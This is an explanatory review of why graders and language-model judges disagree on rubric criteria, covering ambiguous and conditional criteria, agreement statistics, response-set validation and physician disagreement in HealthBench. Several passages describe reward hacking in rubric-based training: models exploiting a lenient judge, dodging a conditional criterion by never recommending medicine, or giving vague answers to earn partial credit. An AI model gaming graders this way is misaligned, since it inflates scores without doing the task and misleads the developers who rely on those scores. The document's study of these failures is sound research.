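# Ambiguous and conditional rubric criteria as causes of disagreement between graders

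## How two careful graders can reach different verdicts on one criterion

A rubric is a written list of requirements, called criteria, for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Developers of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, use them to grade answers that no program can check, such as medical advice or a legal argument. The grader may be a person or another language model, which is then called a judge. For each criterion, the grader records a verdict, usually "met" or "not met". *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test set for judges, defines the task as a function that takes the request, the answer and one criterion, and returns 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not.

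Verdicts add up to a score. In an evaluation, that score goes into a table of results. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely, the score is the reward, and the model changes to suit whoever gives the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

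reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is a verdict of 1 or 0, and each w is a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, or 0.3 for an optional one. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets all three, changing the verdict on the important one to 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0.65. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria, so one verdict usually counts for less. But training compares 16 answers to the same request, so a small difference in reward can change which ones it reinforces.

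In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judges. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after it, so the gain was about twice as large with the best judge as with the worst. Those judges gave one overall rating per answer, whereas Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined verdicts on individual criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the weighted share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and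 21%.

### Four causes of disagreement

Rejection by three stronger models is good evidence against a verdict, but it doesn't explain why the graders differ. Sometimes one of them has made an error. Liu and colleagues describe an ethics question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. One criterion required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Both ratings cover the whole rubric, but an answer that failed an essential item could not score 4.99.

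A second cause is ambiguous wording, which allows two or more readings that give different verdicts. For example, "The answer names two risks of surgery and anaesthesia" could mean two risks in total or two of each. An answer with one risk of each passes on the first reading and fails on the second. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a subtler case, an OpenAI rubric for political bias in ChatGPT that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. A judge has to adopt one reading to give a verdict, and the verdict doesn't show which one it was.

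An underspecified criterion can be plainly worded and still leave the grader something to decide, often a threshold. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners score the same essays from 0 to 10. One essay reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. All three saw the omission, but the official grading regulation has no rule for how many points to deduct for it. Some judge prompts set one threshold for every criterion, as in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), where partial satisfaction counts as 0. This makes verdicts more uniform, whether or not a given criterion was meant to be that strict.

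Studies do not always draw the line between error and underspecification in the right place. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, the answer correctly named the hormone motilin but left out the mechanism that a second essential criterion required, and the two judges gave 4.00 and 2.63. Liu and colleagues attributed the gap to how strictly each judge applies explicit criteria. But they asked the judges for one overall rating and listed the criteria without weights, so the judges had no instruction on how much to deduct for a missing item. The disagreement looks at least as much like the result of an open threshold as like an error.

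The fourth cause is an unstated rule for when a criterion applies.

### A criterion whose condition does not hold

The criterion "If the answer recommends a medicine, it states the dose" is conditional because it requires a dose only when the answer recommends a medicine. It requires nothing of an answer that recommends only rest and water for a mild headache.

One grader records "met" because the answer broke no rule and, in standard logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part is true. This is called a vacuous pass. Another grader looks for a dose, finds none and records "not met", perhaps because they think whoever wrote the criterion expected a good answer to recommend something. A third records "does not apply" because the answer offers nothing to test. All three have read the answer correctly and understood every word of the criterion. They differ over the applicability decision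 (whether the condition holds) and over what to record when it doesn't.

Many judge prompts don't settle this case. The one in *RuACT* (2026) allows only PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT. It includes a worked example in which the answer "Apples are red" passes the criterion "Does not mention strawberries", and by analogy the headache answer should pass too. But the prompt also requires NOT_PRESENT if any required part is missing, and a dose looks like a required part. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading toolkit, offers a third verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS, but it is meant for answers that provide too little information to judge. The headache answer provides enough, since it clearly recommends no medicine. A true "does not apply" verdict also needs a scoring rule, since the criterion can drop out of the total or still count in some way.

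The convention affects which behavior is rewarded in training. If graders mark the criterion "met" when a response recommends no medicine, a model can earn the points by never recommending one. If they mark it "not met", the model can earn the points by recommending medicines, with doses, to people who don't need them.

Some conditions depend on the request rather than the answer. "If the user asks about a child, the answer gives a child's dose" applies to every answer to a given request or to none of them. An author who writes a separate rubric for each request, as Gunjal and colleagues do with a model's help, can keep or delete the criterion in advance. With a generic rubric, the grader has to decide whether the criterion applies, but only once per request. Nobody can decide whether the medicine criterion applies until the answer exists, and it may apply to one answer to a request but not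 to another. Its condition may also be ambiguous, since it is unclear whether "some people find that ibuprofen helps" recommends a medicine.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, makes graders look more consistent than they are when nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose two graders apply the medicine criterion to 100 answers. Most of the answers recommend no medicine, and both graders usually mark the criterion as met for those.

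| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Judge A: not met | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judges agree on 84 of the 100 answers. Each marks 88% as met, and two judges assigning verdicts at random at that rate would agree on 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.24. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. If both judges had split their verdicts evenly between "met" and "not met", the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

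Published agreement figures also fall when corrected for chance. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade reports from automated research tools, and the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed most often, at 27.9%, on criteria about critical analysis. Fleiss' kappa applies the correction to more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and ordered scales such as marks out of 10.

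Macro F1 measures how well a judge's verdicts match a set of reference verdicts. It scores "met" and "not met" separately, combining precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of the reference verdicts of that kind that the judge finds), and then averages the scores for the two kinds. With judge A as the reference in the table above, judge B gets 0.91 on "met", 0.33 on "not met" and 0.62 overall. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two graders rank the same answers, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

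Any of these measures can describe agreement among judges or agreement with experts, and the two can differ. On the 15 Thai essays that all three examiners scored, a panel of three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, against 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three most contested essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so the models' apparent advantage came almost entirely from the gap in the regulation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 26 models. On the contested essays, 22 scored in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading, which the regulation equally permits. Fifteen essays is a small sample, but it shows that judges can agree closely on a point that qualified people dispute.

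### Telling error from the rest

A practical test is whether the grader would change the verdict after rereading the answer, or only after learning what the criterion means. If rereading is enough, the first verdict was an error. The grader who marked the headache answer "not met" would still find no dose after rereading it, but would change the verdict if the criterion said what to record when there is no medicine.

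In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided for 500 pairs of sentences whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own reason for it. For example, one annotator decided that a text giving a price of 5 or 6 cents supported the claim that a newspaper insert can cost $5, but later rejected that reasoning.

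When the annotators reviewed their own reasons a second time, they failed to confirm about 11% of them. Dropping those reasons raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so error explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The sentence pairs came from a collection with known disagreement, which keeps both alpha values low. The annotators also saw one another's reasons during the second review, and some may have changed their minds because they found a colleague's reading persuasive, so the 11% probably overstates the rate of simple mistakes.

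Rereading is a weaker check for model judges, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran three models three times each on the same essays, and each model agreed with itself at an alpha between 0.88 and nearly 1. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the cases where the two judges strongly disagreed, and rereading would not expose leniency that consistent. Spelling out the criterion's meaning is more informative for a model, because if the verdict still contradicts a criterion whose meaning is plain, the judge is in error.

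Pan and colleagues removed unclear cases from their test set. When four judges disagreed about a criterion, two further models reviewed their arguments, and the case stayed only if those two agreed. On the hard cases that remained, GPT-4o, an older model that many benchmarks have used as their judge, averaged 56% accuracy across "met" and "not met", where chance would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83%. Error therefore seems common even after this filtering. However, human annotators agreed with only 85% of the test set's verdicts in a sample, and two models can agree on one reading of a criterion that is still ambiguous.

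### Wording faults in existing rubrics

The fullest catalogue of what goes wrong in the writing of rubrics comes from Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, an April 2026 paper that later took the title *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Three experts each examined 85 rubrics, which makes 255 annotations. The rubrics came from two human-written collections and three machine-generated ones. The experts began with free-form criticism, had GPT-5.2 propose categories from it, and revised the list over four rounds until no new faults turned up. The first version has eight faults, and three of them make verdicts unreliable:

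| Fault | Example | Human-written rubrics with the fault | Machine-generated rubrics with the fault | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective: evaluative words with nothing to fix their meaning | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | 53% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Non-atomic: several requirements under one verdict | A summary must be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26% | 60% | 0.54 |
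| Ungrounded: a checkable fact without the correct value or a way to check it | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, without the totals | 42% | 47% | 0.73 |

The other five concern what the rubric rewards: wrong or needlessly strict demands, missing requirements, duplicate criteria, scores that are easy to inflate, and rubrics that barely separate good answers from bad ones. Raw agreement between the experts was 86.7% for each of the three faults in the table, but after correction for chance, agreement was much higher for "ungrounded" than for "non-atomic".

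Qi and colleagues also tested automatic detection on 50 rubrics and report an F1 of up to 0.86, but only for the subjective fault and with the detection threshold tuned on the same 50 rubrics. That fault is also so common that detection is easy to overrate. If 70% of rubrics have it, a program that flags every rubric scores 0.82. The language-model detector scored 0 at identifying rubrics with easily inflated scores. Faults were weakly linked to agreement with people, with rubrics averaging 3.66 faults where a judge contradicted human preferences and 3.15 where it matched them.

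The revised version of the catalogue has nine faults. Neither list includes a condition with no rule for what to record when it fails.

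## When both yes and no are reasonable verdicts

A grader who notices that a criterion has two readings usually has nowhere to record it. The form accepts only "met" or "not met", so the grader picks one, and anyone who sees the verdict later will take it for a firm opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the standard way of choosing a model to act as judge. Developers usually have several people rate each answer, treat the majority rating as correct, and pick the model that matches it most often. This procedure can pick a poor judge when more than one rating is correct.

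Graders are usually asked to pick the one option that fits best, which is called forced choice. They can instead be asked for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable. For example, the criterion "The answer names two risks of surgery and anaesthesia" could require two risks in total or two of each. If an answer names one risk of each, a grader who sees both readings has the response set {met, not met}. Under forced choice, the same grader must drop one of these options.

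In an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call a rating task underspecified if it has more possible response sets than options. (Their printed formula also includes tasks with equal numbers of each, but they treat those as fully specified.) A task with the options "met" and "not met" is underspecified because it has three possible response sets (only "met", only "not met", or both). Adding a third option, "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, makes the task fully specified.

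Their term describes the options on the form, while "underspecified criterion" describes the wording. Adding a "maybe" option therefore fixes the task by their definition but leaves the criterion just as vague.

### How a reading becomes a verdict

Guerdan and colleagues model the verdicts that a group of graders gives to one answer on one criterion:

O = F(Eθ*)

O is the share of graders who choose each option. A grader's response set is the options they would consistently accept if they worked carefully, and θ* is the share of graders with each response set. Suppose 30% of graders would accept only "met", 30% only "not met", and 40% either.

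E covers lapses of attention by giving the probability that a grader who holds one response set reports another. Suppose graders who would accept only one verdict make no mistakes, but 10% of those who would accept either overlook a reading. Half of that 10% miss "met" and half miss "not met". The reported response sets are then 32% "met", 32% "not met" and 36% both.

F covers the step from a response set to a single verdict. Graders with one option in their set choose it. If those with both choose "met" a quarter of the time, the result is:

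- "met": 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.41
- "not met": 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.59

The majority verdict is "not met". If the graders who could have chosen either verdict had chosen "met" three quarters of the time, it would be "met", even though nobody would have read the answer or the criterion differently.

Inferring the response sets from the verdicts is harder. A split of 41% to 59% could also come from a group with no doubts, in which 41% would accept only "met" and 59% only "not met". Even a researcher who knows F has two equations for three unknown shares. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified. More graders won't help, because they only make the estimates of the same two shares more precise.

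In the dispute over the Thai bar essay, for example, the marks don't show whether the examiner who gave 1 point thought a 7 was defensible. If so, a rule on deductions would probably end the dispute. If not, the examiners disagree about how serious the omission is, and any rule would have to overrule at least one of them.

The model also assumes that E and F are the same for everyone who grades a given answer. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real graders may differ. Some people probably resolve every doubt against the answer, and one such person can decide the majority on a panel of three.

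### Losing agreement without an error

Suppose a person and two judges grade 100 answers on one criterion. Each cell below gives the grader's response set, then the grader's forced-choice verdict.

| Answers | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | met → met | met → met | met → met |
| 20 | not met → not met | not met → not met | not met → not met |
| 10 | not met → not met | not met → not met | met → met |
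| 30 | both → met | both → not met | met → met |

The person and judge A agree on the response set for all 100 answers. But when both verdicts are reasonable, the person gives the answer the benefit of the doubt and judge A doesn't, so their verdicts match on only 70 answers, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Neither has made an error, and rereading the answers wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Judge B passes 10 answers that plainly fail and never identifies the second reading. But it happens to pass the 30 doubtful answers, as the person did, so it matches the person on 90 answers, with a kappa of 0.74, and standard validation would choose it.

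Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing response sets instead. Each set becomes a pair of numbers, with a 1 for every option it contains, so "met" alone is (1, 0) and both options together are (1, 1). The distance between two sets is the sum of the squared differences, and a judge's score is the average distance over all answers. Judge A scores 0, which is perfect. Judge B's distance is 2 on 10 answers and 1 on 30, so it scores 0.5. With several graders, or several runs of one judge, each number in the pair is the share of graders or runs whose set contains that option.

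How much it matters that judge B misses the ambiguity depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. A cautious developer might withhold the point whenever "not met" is reasonable. Using the person's response sets, that developer would withhold it on 60 answers. Judge A's sets give the same 60, but judge B's give only 20.

This advantage disappears if the developer keeps asking judge A for single verdicts. In training, judge A would then deny the point to 30 answers that the person would have passed, so the 70% agreement would correctly indicate a problem. The simplest fix is to tell judge A in the prompt to record "met" whenever both verdicts are reasonable, which raises its agreement with the person from 70% to 100%. This rule doesn't help with judge B, which treats no cases as doubtful. It also doesn't record which answers were doubtful, so whoever maintains the rubric never learns that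 the criterion needs rewriting.

By the same arithmetic, judges can agree with each other more often than they agree with experts. A third judge with the same response sets and strictness as judge A would agree with judge A on every answer, but each would match the person on 70.

### Choosing among real judges

The published experiments by Guerdan and colleagues cover 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, standard validation chose a judge that performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The first preprint reported 34%, but that figure came from only five models and a single dataset of toxic comments, so the later figure replaces it. The project's GitHub README includes an example in which OpenAI's o3-Mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice.

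A later preprint, which tests eight judges, describes the set-up in detail. Three tasks involve inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four involve rating news summaries for relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency, and one involves deciding whether an article supports a given sentence. Two involve rating chatbot replies. The last involves rating the toxicity of online comments, and for this task Guerdan and colleagues deliberately sampled contested cases. They used 200 items per task and gave each item to each judge ten times in both formats, one asking for the option that best applied and the other for all options that could reasonably apply.

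The human ratings in these datasets were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They used a parameter β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. The judges had answered in both formats, so the researchers could estimate β for each judge. They then used values from the range of those estimates to simulate people's responses.

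The researchers scored the judges on two tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is among a model's outputs. An output counted as having the property if a large enough share of response sets included the positive option. For each measure of agreement, they calculated how much worse the judge that ranked first on that measure did at the task than the best judge available.

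The judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 for one model to 0.53 for another. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on this task, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard validation does not always fail, since on one of the inference tasks Cohen's kappa led to the same choice of judge as the direct test of bias. These models are old by now, and newer ones may resolve doubtful cases differently.

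The fluency result comes from the setting β = 0, in which the simulated people have no hidden doubts. The ranking went wrong because the judges' response sets differed from their forced choices, and the researchers scored the jobs on response sets. A developer who validates a judge with a "met or not met" prompt and then uses the same prompt would not have this problem. Some of the reported loss therefore comes from testing a judge in one format and using it in another.

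A bigger uncertainty is how people would have answered, since no person in the experiments gave a response set. In the simulations, judges chosen with the best forced-choice measure were nearly as good as those chosen with response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Whether response sets are worth collecting therefore depends on whether β for real graders is above that range, which the experiments cannot show. Rubric criteria are often more specific than "is this summary fluent?", which should lower β, but Qi and colleagues found that subjective wording is common in rubrics.

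The advice is unsettled for developers who have only forced-choice ratings. The better measures compare the whole spread of human ratings with the spread of a judge's repeated ratings, instead of comparing majorities. The result of one such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on which spread comes first, and the preprint's main text and appendix contradict each other on which order works better. The README by lguerdan recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the same result in either order.

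### Does "maybe" record doubt or avoid a decision?

Their first recommendation is to specify the task fully where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option. This requires no extra computation. The proof about response sets shows that in a fully specified task without lapses, the share of graders who choose each option is exactly the share who hold the matching response set. In the earlier example, the verdicts would be 30% "met", 30% "not met" and 40% "maybe".

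The case for "maybe" rests on that proof, because all 11 tasks in the experiments were underspecified. People may not use the option as the instructions intend. Suppose 40% of graders choose "maybe" because they are unsure, and 20% of the graders with a firm view also choose it to avoid deciding. The "maybe" share rises to 52%, and no one can tell from the totals which graders were unsure.

Adding some answers with an undisputed verdict would help, because "maybe" is never justified on those. If graders choose "maybe" for 20% of them and evade equally often on other answers, the true share of doubtful graders is (0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 40% again. But graders probably evade more when the answer is hard, so the corrected figure is likely to still include some evasion.

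A written reason is a more direct check. A grader who can explain both readings of "two risks" has found an ambiguity in the criterion. One who writes "not sure whether nausea counts as a risk" has found that the criterion doesn't set a clear threshold for what counts. One who writes "not sure whether this drug causes nausea" lacks a fact. All three might choose "maybe", but only the first two have found something the criterion's writer can fix. A conditional criterion also needs a separate "does not apply" option for cases where its condition doesn't hold.

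The new verdict also needs a score. In the earlier example with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, half credit for a "maybe" on the important criterion would give a reward of 0.825, midway between 0.65 and 1. In training, this could reward a model for answers vague enough to leave the judge undecided. Giving no credit avoids that, but then "maybe" scores the same as "not met". Guerdan and colleagues similarly combine "no" and "unsure" into a single option in their toxicity data, which discards any doubt those raters recorded.

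### What response sets cost

Where a task can't be fully specified, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people for response sets. This is practical for a yes-or-no criterion, which has only three possible sets (yes, no, or both), whereas a five-point scale has 31. The summary tasks originally used a five-point scale, but because each summary had only eight ratings, the researchers reduced it to two options, counting 4 and 5 as positive.

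The burden on graders is unknown. The README by lguerdan suggests that response sets may be quicker for simple yes-or-no questions, because graders don't have to choose between two acceptable options, and slower when there are many options, but it cites no measurements of either.

If forced-choice ratings already exist, the recommended way to save effort is to collect about 100 ratings as both forced choices and response sets, and use them to estimate how often graders who chose one verdict would also accept the other. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets. But the simulations favoured the method, because they gave every item in a task the same rate (β), as the estimate assumes. In practice, graders who choose "not met" may often also accept "met" on doubtful cases, but not on clear ones.

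The assumption is even harder to defend for rubrics. The framework is meant for tasks in which every item has the same instructions, but each criterion in a rubric is a separate instruction. A generic rubric with 10 criteria would need about 1,000 paired ratings, or about 100 for each criterion. Where each request has its own rubric, a criterion may never be applied to 100 answers. Pooling the criteria gives a single average, which hides the few ambiguous ones that the exercise was meant to find.

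A sample of criteria for collecting response sets should include some with no recorded disagreement. Sampling only criteria on which graders already disagree would save money, but it would miss every ambiguous criterion on which they all resolve the doubt the same way. If every grader sees two readings and records "met", their forced-choice verdicts agree perfectly.

Careless response sets can mislead too. According to lguerdan, rankings of judges stay stable even when people fill in the sets hastily, but the proof requires that people's mistakes don't favour the worse judge. In the example with judges A and B, suppose the person hurries and reports only "met" for the 30 doubtful answers. Judge A's average distance rises from 0 to 0.3 and judge B's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the worse judge comes first. Guerdan and colleagues found stable rankings in simulations where the judges' deviations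 from the human ratings were random and unrelated to the people's mistakes, but a hurried person and a weak judge could easily overlook the same second reading.

Graders can also avoid a decision by ticking both options every time. The distance measure penalizes a judge that does this, as long as the person it is compared with is careful. In the example, such a judge would score 0.7, worse than judge B. The measure can't identify people who do this, because their response sets are the standard for everyone else. They could be identified using items with undisputed answers, as can people who overuse "maybe".

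Before paying for new ratings, developers can recalculate the ranking of judges for a range of β values. If the same judge comes first at every value, the hidden doubts that β represents wouldn't change the choice of judge, and the money is better spent on rewriting the criteria.

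## Physicians grading medical answers: how much disagreement comes from the criterion

Rewriting a criterion reduces disagreement between graders only if its wording was causing it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed a large public collection of physicians' verdicts to find the causes of disagreement. They concluded that better rubrics alone would not raise the maximum achievable agreement, but their numbers allow for wording to play a larger role than that conclusion suggests.

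### Which criteria a conversation gets

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message for a model to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, so meeting one lowers the score. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum it could have earned. For example, if a conversation has three criteria, worth 5, 7 and −8 points, an answer that meets all three gets 4 out of 12, or 0.33.

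Physicians wrote most of these criteria for a single conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas studied verdicts on 34 other criteria, which recur across many conversations. These 34 belong to HealthBench Consensus, a separate part of the benchmark that covers 3,671 conversations and is labeled "Validated by 2+ Physicians" by OpenAI. A conversation's rubric includes one of these criteria only if most of the physicians consulted agreed it was appropriate there. The verdicts come from these same conversations, as Ren points out in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which repackages some of them for testing judges.

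So physicians had decided whether a criterion applied before grading began, at least where the condition depends on the request. For example, a conversation about crushing chest pain would include a criterion that requires sending the user to hospital, but one about a mild rash would not. Graders of the rash conversation then don't have to choose between marking that criterion "met" because it doesn't apply and marking it "not met". They still have to decide whether a condition holds when it depends on the answer.

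This arrangement moves the condition out of the criterion's text, and the text can look odd without it. Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) prints one of the 34 criteria, which fails any answer that asks the user for more information. That rule makes sense only if the user has already supplied enough. A grader who thinks the user left out something important can fail an answer that reasonably asks for it or disregard the criterion's text, but can't record that the criterion shouldn't have been included.

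Graders may well have such doubts. Physicians agreed on a category for each of HealthBench's emergency conversations: an emergency, a possible emergency that depends on further facts, or no emergency. For *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five emergency physicians rate each of 230 conversations from the two milder categories on four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They classed 61 as ambiguous. A panel divided only between two neighbouring levels cannot reach their threshold for ambiguity, so in each of the 61 at least two physicians were at least two levels apart. Not every such split casts doubt on HealthBench's category, because home monitoring and a doctor's visit within two days are two levels apart and neither is an emergency.

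### How often physicians split

In the data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. The verdict was "met" 77% of the time, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

That last figure counts any split as a disagreement, however lopsided. Borgohain and Mariathas also use the share of pairs of graders who disagree:

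D = 2 × (number who say met) × (number who say not met) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of graders. If three of five say "met", D is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.6, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs of physicians disagree. With two graders, D can only be 0 or 1, and 94.1% of the cases have exactly two. A one-to-one split doesn't show whether physicians in general are evenly divided on the case or whether one of the two holds a rare opinion.

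The average of D is about 0.22. Two graders who each marked 77% of cases "met" at random would disagree on 35%, so agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.38.

Physicians also disagree when they have no criteria to apply. In *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had three physicians choose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. A two-to-one split has a D of 0.67, so the average D across all pairs is about 0.30. The comparison with HealthBench is loose, because choosing between two good answers may be harder than checking a requirement, but perfect wording probably would not bring HealthBench's figure down to zero.

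The split among physicians also limits how well any judge can match them. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI uses as its grader, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. When physicians are compared with one another, they score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. The model therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, but we can infer little from this about its verdicts on the cases they dispute.

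### Dividing up the variance

Variance measures how much a set of numbers differs. With "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, it is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts that are "met". It is 0 when all verdicts are the same and 0.25 when they divide evenly. Borgohain and Mariathas treat each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

They then estimate how much of the variance each part contributes.

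| Part | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | Everything specific to the case or the occasion |

A physician's pass rate typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a criterion's by about 17 (these figures are the square roots of the variances). Differences in physicians' strictness therefore explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the verdicts of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

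The 81.8% includes differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. The model has no term for the answer, so if one answer clearly gives a dose and another clearly doesn't, the difference between the verdicts on those answers goes into the remainder even when every physician grades both the same way.

A rough calculation separates disagreement over particular cases from differences between cases that physicians agree on. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance among verdicts on the same case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Here that variance is 0.11, or about 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% due to leniency leaves about 58.5% for disagreement over particular cases. The rest of the remainder, 23.3% of the total variance, comes from differences between cases that physicians agree on.

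Even the 58.5% combines lapses of attention with settled differences of opinion, and the data can't separate them because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that similar inconsistency might make up 20 to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench, but this is a guess based on a different task.

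### A small share of disagreement

Physicians can agree that answers rarely meet a criterion, so Borgohain and Mariathas ran a second analysis of whether the graders of a case disagreed. The criterion accounts for 3.9% of the variance when disagreement is measured as a simple split and 3.6% with the pairwise measure. A logistic model, which works with odds instead of percentages, gives 6.9%.

With two graders per case, no cause of disagreement could explain anywhere near 100% of the variance, so these figures are less negligible than they sound. Suppose graders use two criteria equally often. One is so clear that graders never disagree on it. The other is so ambiguous that, for any answer, half of all physicians would mark it "met" and half "not met". Two random graders would disagree on only half of the second criterion's cases, because in the other half they would happen to read it the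 same way. Overall disagreement is then 25%, which gives a variance of 0.1875, and the difference between the criteria contributes 0.0625 of that. The criterion is the sole cause of disagreement in this example, yet it accounts for only a third of the variance, and the rest comes from chance in which physicians graded which case.

A share of 3.9% means that the criteria's disagreement rates typically differ from the average of 22.7% by about 8 points. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases for a criterion that far below the average, and on about 31% for one that far above it. Anyone maintaining a rubric would want to know which criteria have the higher rate.

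### What the test of wording measured

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether graders disagreed more on criteria with more normative language, which requires the grader to judge how good or fitting something is. They had three models sort the requirements in the 34 criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and they accounted for the length of the criterion and of the answer.

Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more normative language. Each additional standard deviation of normative language multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.22, enough to raise a rate of 22.5% to about 26%. Neither length had a reliable effect. The pseudo R², which measures how much better the model predicts than one that assumes the same rate for every case, was only 1.2%. Across the 34 criteria, the correlation between normative language and disagreement was 0.31, which could be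 due to chance with so few criteria (p = 0.073).

The measure was unreliable. One model classed 71% of the requirements as normative and another 91%, and Fleiss' kappa across the three models was only 0.43. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The criteria also varied little, because most of the requirements were normative and physicians had already reviewed all 34 criteria. Criteria that physicians wrote once for a single conversation may vary much more.

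Normative language is also different from ambiguity. "The answer names two risks of surgery and anaesthesia" has two readings, even though it contains no evaluative word. Physicians might hardly ever disagree about "The answer is polite", which is evaluative. The 1.2% is a result about only one feature of wording, so it can't be applied to the others.

### Clear for most answers, unclear for one

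Both analyses of how much disagreement comes from the criterion compare averages, so they can detect only criteria that are unusually contentious across all their cases. Most criteria, however, are ambiguous only for certain answers.

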